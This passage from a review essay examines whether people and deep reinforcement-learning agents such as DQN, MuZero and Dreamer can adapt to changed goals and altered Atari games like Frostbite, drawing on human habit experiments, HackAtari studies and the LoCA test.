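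Either explanation suggests a limit on how well people can switch goals in a game they know. A Frostbite player who has spent an hour building igloos may have paid little attention to when and where fish appear. If so, the player would have some learning to do when switching to catching fish, for the same reason that a network trained on the score might not have learned to tell fish from blocks.

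People sometimes keep what they know about a task separate from any one goal. *Generalizing to generalize* used mazes in which the location of the reward and the keys that moved the player could vary separately. Players had to learn both to reach the reward, but knowing how to move is useful whatever the goal. They treated the two as separate or linked depending on the kind of task.

### Slower responses and leftover errors

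People also make mistakes when they already know how to do both the old task and the new one. In task-switching experiments, a person alternates between two easy tasks, such as judging whether a digit is odd and judging whether it is greater than five. Responses are slower and less accurate just after a switch, even when the person knows it is coming. The delay is usually a fraction of a second, far less than the time needed to retrain a network, but it could matter in a game like Frostbite, where the player's character drowns if a jump comes too late.

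Reversal-learning experiments produce more persistent errors. A person learns which of two options pays off more often, and the experimenter then swaps them without saying so. People typically keep choosing the option that used to be better for several tries. If the better option pays off only some of the time, this is partly sensible, because one or two losses might be bad luck. The errors reflect the time people take to notice the change as well as the time they take to respond to it. Players in Lake and colleagues' task are told the new goal and don't have to detect a change, so they would probably adapt faster than people do in reversal learning.

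### Habits that are hard to produce in people

Lake and colleagues acknowledged that practice might turn a skill into an inflexible habit. Studies of rats provide good evidence for this. After a rat learns to press a lever for food, experimenters either let it eat its fill of that food or make it feel sick after eating the food. When the rat returns to the lever, it receives no food, so it can't learn anything new from pressing. Rats that had moderate training press less than they would for food they still want, but rats that had long training keep pressing.

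In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) wrote that they knew of only one experiment in which longer training had produced a habit in people. In that 2009 experiment, 31 people pressed keys to earn M&M's and Fritos, some for one day and others for three. They then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Those who had trained for three days cut back less on pressing for that snack than those who had trained for one.

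De Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce habits through longer training and failed each time. In one experiment, 74 students learned to press a foot pedal whenever a signal warned of a shock to one wrist. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students that it would receive no more shocks. Pressing in response to that wrist's signal fell by 74%, compared with 2% for the other wrist's signal. Students who had practiced each signal 33 times were not clearly less flexible than those who had practiced it twice.

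A second version used loud noises and up to 96 practice trials per signal. Presses for the harmless signal fell by 79%. Some needless presses remained, since people were responding correctly about 90% of the time by the end of training. But people who trained for two days were no less flexible than those who trained briefly.

De Wit and colleagues also repeated the snack experiment with 64 people. The three-day group trained for 96 minutes and pressed the keys about 8,600 times on average, while the one-day group trained for 16 minutes and pressed them about 1,900 times. Both groups cut back by similar amounts on pressing for the snack they had just eaten. A smaller replication in the Netherlands didn't produce the habit either.

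The two training times are close to the time that Ullman and Tenenbaum, and the professional tester, spent practicing Frostbite. The key-pressing results suggest that this much practice doesn't make people keep pursuing their old goal. The comparison is rough, because Frostbite players must coordinate many moves and might come to make some of them automatically. The experiments also provide little evidence about people who have played for hundreds of hours.

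In another of the five experiments, people learned which key to press for coins and then heard that some of the coins had lost their value in a stock market crash. They now lost points for pressing for a worthless coin, and each signal stayed on the screen for only one second. The 43 participants mostly pressed for the coins that still had value, and did so equally well whether they had seen a signal 160 times or 32 times. Six people, however, seem to have failed because they misunderstood the new instructions.

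People may still form habits that these tests miss. Telling someone that a coin is worthless may prompt them to stop and think, which could hide a habit that would show up when they were distracted. De Wit and colleagues suspect that their tests aren't sensitive to the effects of longer training. In another standard test, the response that used to earn a reward now prevents it. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) report in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* that this test also misses the effects of long training.

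Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn that researchers may also make the opposite error, mistaking a deliberate action for a habit, if they haven't really made the reward undesirable. A person who keeps pressing for M&M's may still want some. So neither the one success nor the later failures establish how much practice makes a human skill inflexible.

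### How much of the Frostbite claim has been tested on people

The experiments above support the claim most strongly for goals that change the value of events in the game, such as catching fish. People who see new gem prices can make profitable choices without feedback, though what they happened to learn earlier often limits those choices. Getting the lowest score is also a goal of this type. In one experiment, researchers asked people to lose a simple card game on purpose, and a later section compares their results with a neural network's.

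There is much less evidence about the other goals on the list. Rewards in the gem and castle games simply add up, so neither game has a goal like stopping just short of 300 points or touching each floe exactly once. None of the experiments tests beating a friend narrowly, teaching someone or hunting for Easter eggs. Participants also make one to three choices per round, usually with time to think, whereas a Frostbite player makes a long series of timed jumps. People may understand a new goal immediately and still need several attempts to achieve it. Finishing each level at the last possible moment, for example, requires a sense of timing that a player who always hurried would not have developed.

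Lake and colleagues' first conjecture, that people can redirect themselves "with little or no additional learning", therefore looks right for small tasks and plausible for the simpler Frostbite goals. Their second conjecture, that only planning with a general model could explain this, has less support. People seem to get a good part of their flexibility from reusing old solutions and stored predictions, which takes less computation than planning but fails in predictable situations. Gershman, one of the 2016 paper's four authors, also worked on several of the experiments that suggest this.

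Old rewards in DQN's replay memory could hold the network back for more than two hours of play at normal speed, so a person who needed ten minutes to get used to a new goal would still be much faster. To measure how quickly people adapt, researchers would have to teach them Frostbite, give them a new goal and record their first attempt as well as their later ones.

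## Whether people's earlier experience makes the comparison unfair

People bring years of related experience to a new video game, while a DQN starts from random weights. A reviewer of the 2016 paper objected that the two are therefore solving different tasks. For a person, Frostbite is one more problem in a long series of similar ones. Lake and colleagues agreed and called this "another way of putting our point". They answered that people never start from scratch, so machines meant to learn like people should also begin new tasks with a good deal of prior knowledge.

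### What the reply saves

The reply is a partial concession on learning speed. DQN practiced for 924 hours and the professional for two, but the professional already knew a great deal, so the figures can't show whether people learn in a better way or just start with more knowledge. The comparison still supports the more modest claim that people have something useful that DQN lacks, which is enough for Lake and colleagues. They take no position on whether infants are born with their grasp of objects and of other people's aims or learn it very early.

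The claim about changed goals depends less on people's earlier experience. By the time the goal changes, both the person and the network have learned the game, and the network has played it far more. Training a DQN on hundreds of other games first might help it relearn faster, but it still couldn't switch goals on request, because it has no input that specifies the goal.

Earlier experience still helps people when goals change. They can follow the instruction "get the lowest score" only because they already understand language, and most have practiced changing goals, for instance by letting a child win a game. DQN had neither advantage, so its failure to switch may be due to how DeepMind trained it and what inputs it had, rather than to a limit of neural networks in general.

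The psychologist Richard Cooper made a similar distinction in *Deep-learning networks and the functional architecture of executive control*, one of 27 commentaries that *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published with the paper in 2017. He called the comparison of practice times unreasonable because it leaves out what the human player already knew. But he accepted that game-playing networks are "undoubtedly inflexible" when rewards or goals change. He thought networks might pick up an intuitive grasp of physics and psychology with broad enough training. To switch goals without human help, they would also need separate parts for setting goals, detecting when a plan is failing and changing course.

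### How beginners learn Frostbite

Tenenbaum and Gershman, who co-wrote the 2016 paper, soon helped run a proper experiment on human learning speed. For *Human Learning in Atari*, Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues (2017) recruited people online to each play one of four Atari games that was new to them: Frostbite (71 people), Venture (18), Amidar (19) or Stargunner (19). The players knew only that they could use the arrow keys and the space bar. They played for at least 15 minutes and could earn a bonus for high scores.

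In all four games, people did better than random play within the first minute. In three they reached the professional tester's level within 15 minutes, and in Amidar they were approaching it. Within a few minutes they also passed the scores that an improved DQN had reached after 46 and 115 hours. In Frostbite and Venture they even passed the score it had reached after 920 hours, but Tsividis and colleagues had chosen those two games because people do better than the network in them, and the other two because the network does better. The graphs also somewhat overstate how well the beginners did against the professional, because they compare each person's best score so far with the professional's average.

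Tsividis and colleagues concede that the comparison with the network's early scores is unfair, because people start with a working visual system and the network has to learn to see. They therefore also compared how fast people and the network were improving when their scores were equal, which makes some allowance for the time the network spends learning to see. But a person and a network with the same score may still have learned very different amounts about how games work.

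To find out which knowledge helps, Tsividis and colleagues had three more groups play Frostbite under different conditions. One group played with the birds, fish, crabs and clams blurred into generic shapes. Before playing, another group watched an 86-second video of a fairly good player, and a third read the original manual and answered a few questions about it.

| Condition | Players | Average score in first game | 95% confidence interval |
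|---|---|---|---|
| Normal game | 71 | 356 | 167 to 545 |
| Blurred animals | 63 | 417 | 216 to 618 |
| Video first | 72 | 1,144 | 683 to 1,605 |
| Manual first | 72 | 1,848 | 1,144 to 2,552 |

Blurring the animals made no clear difference. Tsividis and colleagues had expected knowledge of particular things, such as ice and birds, to matter little. They think people learn fast because of more general habits, such as seeing the screen as a set of objects, exploring what those objects do and using what they find out to plan.

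However, the blurring was a mild test of this idea, because the water, floes and igloo stayed recognizable, and a beginner probably needs those most. Knowing about real birds also helps little, because the game's geese, unlike real ones, can push a grown person into a river. And scores varied so much between players that the experiment could have missed a difference of about 200 points in either direction.

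The manual and the video each raised first-game scores past 1,000 points, a level that other players reached after about five minutes of practice. People who watched the video might have copied what they saw, but the manual contains no moves to copy, so its readers had to work out how to play from a description of the game.

Tessler, Goodman and Frank (2017), in *Avoiding frostbite*, found much the same in a small experiment for their commentary. Twenty people played for five minutes. The ten who first read a short description of the game averaged 2,440 points, and the others averaged 1,333. Tessler and colleagues argue that any list of what machines lack should include learning from other people. Even learning by watching seems to depend on earlier experience. Clegg and Corriveau (2017), in *Children begin with the same start-up software*, cite studies in which preschoolers from cultures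 that expect them to learn by observation did better at it than Western children.

These results are relevant to changed goals, even though every player was trying for a high score, because a player who is told a new goal also has to turn words into action on the first attempt. The people who read the manual did that well, with help from knowledge that DQN had no chance to acquire.

### Hiding what looks familiar

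A stronger test hides much more of what people recognize. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, built a game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and a pink enemy, picks up a key and takes it to a door. They then made other versions that looked different but had the same layout, reward and shortest route. A different group of 120 people played each version. The researchers told them to finish as quickly as possible, but not what the goal was.

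| Version | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders that need an unusual series of key presses | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain colored blocks in place of objects and ladders | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space that looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as a coin for the enemy | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| As in the fourth row, with a different look for every platform and ladder | 7.6 | 14.8 |
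| Plain blocks hidden among decoy blocks of many colors | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All of these visual clues hidden | 20 | 40 |

Turning the game on its side, so that things fell sideways, raised the time to about three minutes, as did reversing the arrow keys. The 20 minutes in the last row may be too low, because many people gave up on that version. Dubey and colleagues had to raise the pay from $1 to $2.25 to keep players going.

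People lost the most time when they could no longer pick out objects or rely on similar-looking things to behave alike. This fits the view of Tsividis and colleagues that general expectations matter more than facts about particular things. But those facts mattered too, since replacing objects with plain blocks more than doubled the time people took. The blurring in Frostbite had no such effect, perhaps because a key and a door suggest what to do, while a bird could be food or a threat.

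Nearly everyone who could see the key and the door went to the key first. When these looked like plain blocks, only 42 of 120 people did. So part of people's head start in this game came from guessing the goal. Lake and colleagues' players wouldn't need to guess, because they are told the goal. Guessing can also reduce people's rewards. Dubey and colleagues had 30 people play a simple game with a princess in plain view and rewards in hidden places. The players went straight to the princess, which ended the game, and a program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward. A Frostbite player looking for Easter eggs would also have to avoid going straight for the obvious goal.

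Dubey and colleagues also checked that the altered versions weren't simply harder to see. They trained a reinforcement learning program with a built-in drive to explore on a smaller version of the game, since the full one was too hard for the programs of the time. Hiding the identity of objects, adding decoys or disguising the empty space didn't significantly affect how long the program took. It took nearly twice as long when similar things no longer looked alike. Dubey and colleagues attributed this to the program's convolutional network, which has a built-in bias toward visual similarity because it applies the same filters across the whole image.

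People's head start is large, but most of the gap remains when familiar graphics are hidden. In another small game, people needed about 3,000 key presses with normal graphics and 6,500 with unfamiliar ones, while the program needed about 4 million either way. That made people more than 1,300 times as efficient with normal graphics and about 600 times as efficient with unfamiliar ones. Experiments on adults can reduce the head start but not eliminate it, because people playing a disguised game still know that games have goals, that things fall and that the left arrow moves a character left. When Dubey and colleagues also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys in the fully disguised game, they had great trouble finishing it themselves, despite having played an earlier version hundreds of times.

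### Building knowledge in or learning it

In *Building Machines that Learn and Think for Themselves*, Botvinick, Barrett and colleagues at DeepMind (2017) accepted Lake and colleagues' list of ingredients, including models of the world. They argued that machines should learn the kind of knowledge people have, and objected to designers engineering it in detail by hand. Physics and psychology are mature sciences that a designer can draw on, but nobody has a comparable theory of conversation, Japanese cooking or ice skating. Even Frostbite involves knowledge about igloos, cold water, polar bears, lives and points.

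Botvinick and colleagues also applied the complaint about experience to Lake's own work. Lake and two coauthors had earlier written a program that learns a new handwritten character from a single example. They had built in the idea that characters consist of pen strokes, and they criticized a rival neural network for needing a lot of training beforehand. Botvinick and colleagues replied that the designers got the idea of strokes from their own experience, so the program depends on the designers' "pretraining". This is a good reply as far as counting examples goes. If the count should include what a human player knew before playing Frostbite, it should also include what a programmer knew before writing the program.

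Botvinick and colleagues' view of what a good model contains matters more for changed goals. They think a model should be only as detailed as the agent's tasks require, because an exact model of everything would take too many resources. A model learned only for scoring points might then leave out when fish appear, just as people in the gem experiments may have ignored a gem that was worth nothing. They answer that a model should suit the whole range of tasks an agent is likely to meet. That range would probably include catching fish, but perhaps not touching every floe exactly once. They also point out that having a model isn't enough when goals vary, because the agent must learn how to use it.

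Hansen, Lampinen and colleagues disagree more deeply with Lake and colleagues in *Building on prior knowledge without building it in* (2017). Lake and colleagues want machines to represent knowledge as parts that can combine in new ways, as words do in sentences. Hansen and colleagues think that building this in makes a system less sensitive to context, and that recent progress in vision and translation came from leaving it out. They also doubt that evolution could have supplied ready-made knowledge for recent inventions such as writing.

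Hansen and colleagues suggest instead training networks on many related tasks, including common human ones such as following written instructions. A person learning chess also predicts the opponent's moves, explains positions and listens to a teacher, and all of this feedback shapes what the person learns. Training networks to follow instructions would address changed goals directly, because a network that could do so could be given a new goal.

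Lake and colleagues responded in *Ingredients of intelligence* (2017) that their main point was what machines need, and that they had no objection to machines learning it. They encouraged DeepMind to pursue its approach, but thought that real intuitive physics, intuitive psychology and the ability to recombine knowledge were "unlikely to emerge" from ordinary training of a fairly generic network. Learning these might take a search through many network designs, similar to evolution, which would require much more computation. They preferred to find out first which ingredients work and then ask how a machine could learn them. They also noted that DeepMind itself built knowledge into AlphaGo, its program for the board game Go, including how many stones a move captures.

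Later work gave both sides some support. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (2021) describes EMPA, a program that infers a game's rules, explores to test them and uses the result to plan. It learned about as efficiently as people on 90 simple Atari-style games, often within minutes, and did well on new levels. Built-in knowledge can therefore let a program learn as fast as people. But EMPA starts with a vocabulary for the kinds of objects and rules found in such games, and Botvinick and colleagues doubted that designers could provide that sort of help everywhere.

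### One network or all networks

Lake and colleagues write sometimes about the DQN that learned Frostbite and sometimes about neural networks in general, and the evidence for the two claims is very different. The narrow claim, about DQN, is that a network trained on one game for one reward can't take on a new goal without retraining. This follows from how DQN works, and the experiments on reversed rewards are consistent with it. The reviewer's objection helps explain why the claim is true but doesn't count against it. Cooper accepts the claim outright, and Hansen and colleagues' complaint that the Atari networks began each game from scratch is compatible with it.

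The broad claim is that even neural networks trained on a wide range of tasks would lack human flexibility unless designers also gave them the right kind of structure. DQN's failures are poor evidence for this claim, because DQN had neither the broad experience nor any way to receive a goal. The experiments by Tsividis, Dubey and their colleagues don't support it either. They show how much people's existing knowledge helps them, so a network without such knowledge is a poor basis for judging all networks.

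Pretrained language models now provide a better test, at least of learning speed. In *Reason to Play*, Botos, Kumar and colleagues (2026) found that the best of these models needed about as many moves as people to win at unfamiliar games, while networks trained from scratch needed orders of magnitude more. This is strong evidence against the broad claim for new games, but it doesn't show whether a model that has learned a game for one goal would play it equally well for another.

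## How trained game-playing networks cope with altered Atari games

Networks trained on a game usually play it much worse after researchers alter it, even if the change makes the game easier for people. Most of these experiments don't change the goal, so they test only the half of Lake and colleagues' prediction that concerns new colors and shapes on the screen.

### Frostbite scores since 2016

By 2020 the best specialized agents had passed human level on every game in the standard Atari collection. On Frostbite, where the professional tester averaged 4,335 points, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* reports scores of 5,431 for a DQN and 8,349 for a later variant called M-DQN, both trained for 200 million frames. DeepMind's original DQN stayed under 10% of the professional's level after about the same amount of practice, so newer versions of the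 same basic method score far higher with similar training.

Some standard methods still do badly at Frostbite. In the same tests, PPO scored 301, and IMPALA, which gathers experience from many copies of a game at once, scored 281. Finishing the first igloo earns at least 320 points, so these agents usually failed to complete level 1.

Learning also remains slow. In *Investigating Simple Object Representations in Model-Free Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Davidson and Lake (2020) trained Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, on Frostbite. It averaged 2,443 points after a day's worth of play and 9,748 after a week's worth. One person, Tomer Ullman, scored 3,520 after about five minutes of play.

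### Altering a game through its memory

The source code of the Atari games isn't public, so the HackAtari tool changes a game by overwriting the console's memory while the game runs. In Freeway, for example, ten memory cells hold the colors of the cars, and setting them all to zero turns every car black. The right cell can be hard to find. Pong stores the opponent's position in two places, but the game keeps rewriting one of them, so only changing the other has an effect.

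The first paper on the tool, *HackAtari*, includes a version of Frostbite in which the ice floes don't move. People who already knew the normal game averaged 4,916 points on it and 29,360 on the altered version, while a PPO agent's score fell from 313 to 265. A second PPO agent, trained on the motionless ice, scored 991, so the altered game was easier for machines too, but the first agent failed to take advantage of it.

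This is weak evidence about Frostbite, though. The human averages may come from as few as three people, whose scores varied enormously. An agent that scores 313 has hardly learned the game, so it has little skill to lose.

The 2025 study was much larger. The researchers recruited people online and gave each person one of 15 games. Players practiced the normal game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes while their scores were recorded, and then played an altered version for 15 minutes. Of the 160 people who finished, the researchers kept 128 (134 elsewhere in the paper) after removing those who had stopped playing properly or had technical trouble. The trained networks played the same altered versions with no further training.

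People improved greatly on 11 of the 15 games and clearly on two more. They did slightly worse on Bank Heist and much worse on Ms. Pac-Man. Most of the networks' scores collapsed. IMPALA held up best of the standard networks, but it still lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 games. The table gives typical scores before and after the change for seven of the games.

| Game and change | People | DQN | IMPALA |
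|---|---|---|---|
| Frostbite: floes lined up and motionless | 1,373 → 7,540 | 5,431 → 198 | 281 → 0 |
| Freeway: all cars stopped | 18 → 36 | 27 → 0 | 33 → 35 |
| Boxing: player's boxer turned red | −3 → −1 | 92 → −2 | 94 → −3 |
| Space Invaders: shields moved by three pixels | 238 → 287 | 4,173 → 475 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
| Pong: opponent stands still after hitting the ball | −15 → −12 | 19 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
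| Seaquest: no enemies | 2,626 → 12,192 | 5,916 → 268 | 951 → 0 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 997 → 674 | 4,232 → 602 | 3,652 → 631 |

The Boxing and Space Invaders results closely fit Lake and colleagues' remark about colors and shapes. Changing one boxer's color in Boxing took DQN from near-perfect play to slightly losing. Moving the shields in Space Invaders by three pixels, which many people wouldn't notice, cut its score by almost 90%.

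The Frostbite result is more convincing than the 2024 one because this DQN could play the game well. M-DQN fell even further, from 8,349 to 28. Oddly, the motionless floes also lowered the score of a player that pressed buttons at random, from 71 to 8. Perhaps a moving floe sometimes drifts under a player who jumps at the wrong moment. If so, the altered game is easier only for a player who looks where the floes are.

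The networks' scores didn't always fall. In a version of Asterix that replaces the hero with Obelix, IMPALA's score rose from 3,543 to 240,218. Each item seems to be worth more points in this version, since random play also scored about ten times as much as in the original. A network can do very well in an altered game if its old moves still work.

### How fair the comparison with people is

Part of the human improvement probably comes from practice. Everyone played the normal game first and the altered one last, so they had at least 25 minutes of experience before the change. They could also keep learning during the final 15 minutes, while the networks could not. Practice could explain much of the gain in Frostbite, where beginners improve a lot in their first few minutes. Only about eight or nine people played each game, and the 95% confidence intervals for the two Frostbite averages overlap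 (167 to 2,834 and 1,369 to 15,306).

People also had help from written instructions, which the networks had no way to use. The sample information screen, for Freeway, includes the statement that "all cars are stopped".

The percentage changes also don't show how badly some of the people played. The people in this study kept the skill they had, but in several games they had little. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, they lost heavily in both versions, and DQN's drop from 19 to −15 brought it down to roughly their level. In Space Invaders, DQN still scored more than the people did after losing most of its points.

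None of this explains why the networks got so much worse. A fairer design would give half the players the altered game first and compare everyone's first attempts. The human gains would probably be smaller, but the networks would still lose most of their points when a boxer changed color.

### Right moves for the wrong reasons

The researchers think networks fail because of shortcut learning, in which a network relies on a clue that happens to correlate with the right answer during training. Their clearest example is Pong, where the computer opponent moves its paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below. The height of the opponent's paddle is therefore a good guide to the height of the ball, and earlier work found that trained agents use the opponent's paddle height to position their own paddle.

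An agent can do well at Pong by following the opponent's paddle instead of the ball, as long as the opponent behaves as usual. In an altered version, the opponent stands still from the moment it hits the ball until the player hits it back, so its paddle no longer shows where the ball is. A player who watches the ball should find this version no harder. In *HackAtari*'s tests, a PPO agent's score fell from 16 in the original game to −12.6 in the altered one, while an agent trained against the altered opponent scored 18.1.

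Importance maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most affect a network's choice, would not have revealed the problem. They mark the ball and both paddles, as one would expect if the agent understood the game. They show that the opponent's paddle matters, but not that the agent is using it in place of the ball.

Similar habits may explain some of the other failures. A network that has learned to wait for cars to pass in Freeway could wait forever once the cars stop, though nobody seems to have checked this. People also did worse in the new Ms. Pac-Man maze, losing about a third of their score, compared with 86% for DQN. The researchers suggest that some of the players had memorized a safe route that was useless in the new maze, or were tired.

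Shortcuts are a less satisfying explanation when the change removes what used to earn points. In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to climb to a captured baby kangaroo, but punching monkeys along the way earns about 4.5 times as much. DQN had learned to collect points from monkeys, and its score fell from 9,669 to 19 when the monkeys and falling coconuts were removed. A PPO agent trained from scratch on this version scored zero because it never reached the baby and so never learned that doing so earned points. When the researchers started the agent on a random floor, sometimes close to the baby, it learned to get there.

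People did well in the safe version, with scores rising from 460 to 2,431. Most had probably understood from the game's description that the goal was to rescue the baby. This test comes closer to a changed goal than the others. The scoring rules are the same, but only one way to score remains, and the player has to switch to it. Seaquest without enemies is similar, because players can score only by rescuing divers. The networks' failure in these games suggests that they would also struggle if the monkeys were still there but were no longer worth points.

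### Giving the network objects instead of pixels

Lake and colleagues thought people cope with new situations partly because they see a screen as a set of objects. Researchers have tested this idea by giving networks a list or map of the objects instead of the raw picture.

In the 2025 study, giving agents the locations of objects instead of pixels solved the problem of color changes. When the player's boxer turned red, the score of PPO working from pixels fell from 99 to −1, while a version that received only a map of where the objects were stayed at 96. Object-based input helped much less when the game's behavior changed. The two object-based agents that played Frostbite best fell from 2,821 to 60 and from 1,931 to 70 when the ice floes stood still. The most robust agents overall used decision trees over objects, derived from their learned policies, and lost less than 30% of their performance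 on 9 of the 15 games.

How well an agent copes with altered games depends partly on how objects are described to it. Most object-based agents receive each object's position on the screen, so a treasure just to the right of the player looks like a new situation at every height, and the agent has to learn the same response again for each one. In *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026) instead gave each position relative to the player. They trained agents on 13 Atari games and tested them on HackAtari's altered versions. Agents given relative positions lost 4% of their score, compared with 30% for the same kind of network given ordinary positions. They also learned the normal games better, reaching roughly human level.

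This is a large improvement, but it comes from knowledge the designers supplied. If the whole scene shifts to the left, relative positions stay the same, so the network doesn't have to adapt. As Derstroff and colleagues note, their Atari results are evidence only about shifts of this kind. Relative positions wouldn't help a network stop collecting points when the goal changes.

Davidson and Lake (the first author of the 2016 paper) tested whether identifying objects helps a network learn Frostbite, and presented the work as a step toward that paper's Frostbite challenge. They gave Rainbow eight extra images for each frame, marking the player, the land, the igloo, the bear, other dangerous animals, fish, white floes and blue floes. After a week's worth of play, this network averaged 14,277 points, while one that saw only pixels averaged 9,748. But the two were about equal after the first day,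 so knowing what the objects are doesn't explain why people learn the game in minutes.

The extra images did help with unfamiliar scenes. In later levels the background turns dark, and the pixel-only networks often failed to detect that the igloo was finished, although it looked the same. Davidson and Lake also edited the screen to surround the player with fish, crabs, or aliens from Space Invaders, and measured how much future reward the networks predicted. The pixel-only networks lowered their predictions even for the fish, which are worth points. The networks with object images raised their predictions for fish and lowered them for crabs. Their predictions for aliens rose or fell depending on whether the experimenters had labeled the aliens as fish or as dangerous animals.

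The alien result is less impressive than it sounds, because a label identified the alien as dangerous and the network didn't have to work that out. The hard part for a person meeting a new creature is finding out which kind it is.

A second test required thinking ahead. The player stood on a single floe surrounded by crabs, and the experimenters added more floes. In one version these led to the shore, where the igloo was ready to enter. In two others they led nowhere, and the player was certain to die. The networks barely distinguished the version with an escape route from the other two, even with the object images. They seem to have learned what each object is usually worth, but not how to work out where a new arrangement leads. Lake and colleagues thought people use a model to do this.

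When Davidson and Lake hid the fish image from networks that relied entirely on objects, the median score rose. They suspect that the networks otherwise pursue fish at the expense of finishing the igloo, which earns more in the long run. The networks had therefore learned to tell fish from other objects, as a player trying to catch fish must, but their value estimates still combined the value of fish with that of everything else.

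### Experiments that changed the reward

*HackAtari* also describes experiments with new goals. In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine and normally earns points for shooting enemies. The researchers wanted a more peaceful agent that rescued divers, so they asked ChatGPT to write a reward function for this. A PPO agent then learned to earn more of the new reward. The researchers also used rewards from earlier work, such as one for climbing toward the baby in Kangaroo and one for passing between the poles in Skiing.

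In each case the agent trained on the new reward. These experiments show that a network can learn a different goal in an Atari game, which nobody disputed. They don't show how a network that has already learned one goal performs when the goal changes, or how much retraining it then needs.

The Seaquest reward was meant to encourage peaceful play, but it also encouraged shooting. ChatGPT's code gives 0.1 for reaching a diver and 0.05 for shooting an enemy. An agent could do well by continuing to shoot, so a rising reward is poor evidence that it had adopted the intended goal. The researchers would have had to count divers and shots separately to find out.

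*JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) rewrote more than 45 Atari games, including Frostbite, as code that researchers can edit directly. PPO agents trained on the normal games again tended to do worse on altered ones. Researchers can also change the rewards, for example by punishing an agent for punching or turning bonuses into penalties. With this tool, PPO can train for 100 million steps on one graphics processor in under an hour.

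At that speed, someone could train an agent until it played Frostbite well, reverse the reward and time the relearning within a day.

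## Agents that plan with a learned model

Lake and colleagues attributed people's flexibility to a model of the game that stays valid when the goal changes. Researchers have since built many agents that learn such a model, but several of the best-known adapt poorly when a reward changes. These agents keep relying on values or predictions they worked out under the old reward.

### Planning after a reversal

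In the earlier game with two decisions, a planner with a correct model of where each action leads can find the new best action without playing again. It calculates that B is now worth 0, because the player can choose y there, so "jump" beats "wait", which loses 2 points. The trial-and-error learner was still making mistakes in its twentieth game. But a planner that only flipped the sign of B's old value would choose "wait", even with the same model.

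Frostbite has too many situations for an agent to recalculate the value of each one, so practical agents take shortcuts. Some look a limited number of moves ahead and use a learned estimate of the value of everything later. Others train a policy on games simulated with the model. Both shortcuts work well while the goal stays the same, but when it changes, the learned estimate or policy can still reflect the old goal.

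### The Local Change Adaptation test

To find out whether an agent really makes use of its model when a reward changes, van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, designed the Local Change Adaptation test. Its simplest version is a grid of 25 by 4 squares with two end states, T1 and T2, at opposite ends. The test has three stages:

1. T1 pays 4 points and T2 pays 2. The agent trains over the whole grid until it has mastered the task, which from most squares means going to T1.
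2. T1's reward drops to 1. The agent now starts close to T1, in an area it can't leave, so it experiences the new reward but never revisits the rest of the grid.
3. The agent returns to the whole grid, where T2 is now usually the better destination. The researchers check whether it heads there from the middle straight away.

Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.97, so a reward twice as large as another is the better choice unless it is at least 23 steps further away. T1's reward is twice T2's before the change and half of T2's afterwards, so changing the reward at just one end of the grid reverses the best direction almost everywhere.

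The test resembles the reward revaluation experiments with people, who learned about a new payoff without going through their first choice again. Unlike in Lake and colleagues' thought experiment, nobody tells the agent about the change, so it has to discover the new reward and correct its model. An agent that fails the test might therefore still do well if someone gave it the new reward function. But the test is easier than most of the Frostbite goals in one way, because only one reward changes and the agent has already been to T2 many times.

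Van Seijen and colleagues measured how many training steps each method lost after the change, weighting each step by the share of test games in which the agent still failed to reach T2. These are their results for the grid, rounded:

| Method | Steps lost after the change |
|---|---|
| Model of single steps, recalculating every value | 0 |
| Model of single steps, recalculating only the current square's value | 1,700 |
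| Model that predicts two steps ahead | 24,900 |
| Model that predicts five steps ahead | 34,800 |
| Sarsa, a model-free relative of Q-learning | 14,900 |
| Q-learning | 39,500 |

Full recalculation gave a perfect result even when van Seijen and colleagues made the model learn slowly. Recalculating one value at a time came close to that result on the plain grid. But when the researchers added irrelevant details that multiplied the number of situations by ten, this method lost 15,700 steps, slightly more than Sarsa had lost on the plain grid.

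Agents with models that predict several steps ahead adapted worse than Sarsa. Yet the agent with the five-step model learned a single task from scratch faster than the agent with the one-step model. How quickly an agent learns one task is therefore a poor predictor of how well it adapts, even among agents that have a model.

### How MuZero, PlaNet and Dreamer did

MuZero, a DeepMind program, learns a model and uses it to search through possible moves. It set records on Atari games and played Go, chess and shogi at a superhuman level. Van Seijen and colleagues tested MuZero on Mountain Car, a standard task in which a cart with a weak engine must climb a hill. T1 was the top of the hill, and T2 was coming almost to a stop at the bottom.

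With its best settings, MuZero lost 2,240 steps after the change, compared with 7,300 for Sarsa and zero for an ideal planner. With other settings it lost up to 6,120. MuZero's model evidently helped, but the program still needed practice in places it had already mastered. An earlier planning agent, PlaNet, couldn't learn Mountain Car, so the test couldn't measure how well it adapts.

Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, objected to counting lost steps because almost any learning method, with or without a model, will improve once the agent can explore everywhere again. They tested agents during the second stage, while training was still confined to the area around T1. An agent passed if it came close to the best possible score from starting points throughout the environment.

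They applied this stricter test to PlaNet and DreamerV2, which both learn from images to predict the result and reward of each action. PlaNet searches for a good sequence of actions before each action it takes. *Curious Replay for Model-based Adaptation* (Kauvar, Doyle and colleagues, 2023) describes three steps that Dreamer repeats. It acts and stores the experience, trains its model on random samples of that experience, and trains a policy on sequences that the model generates.

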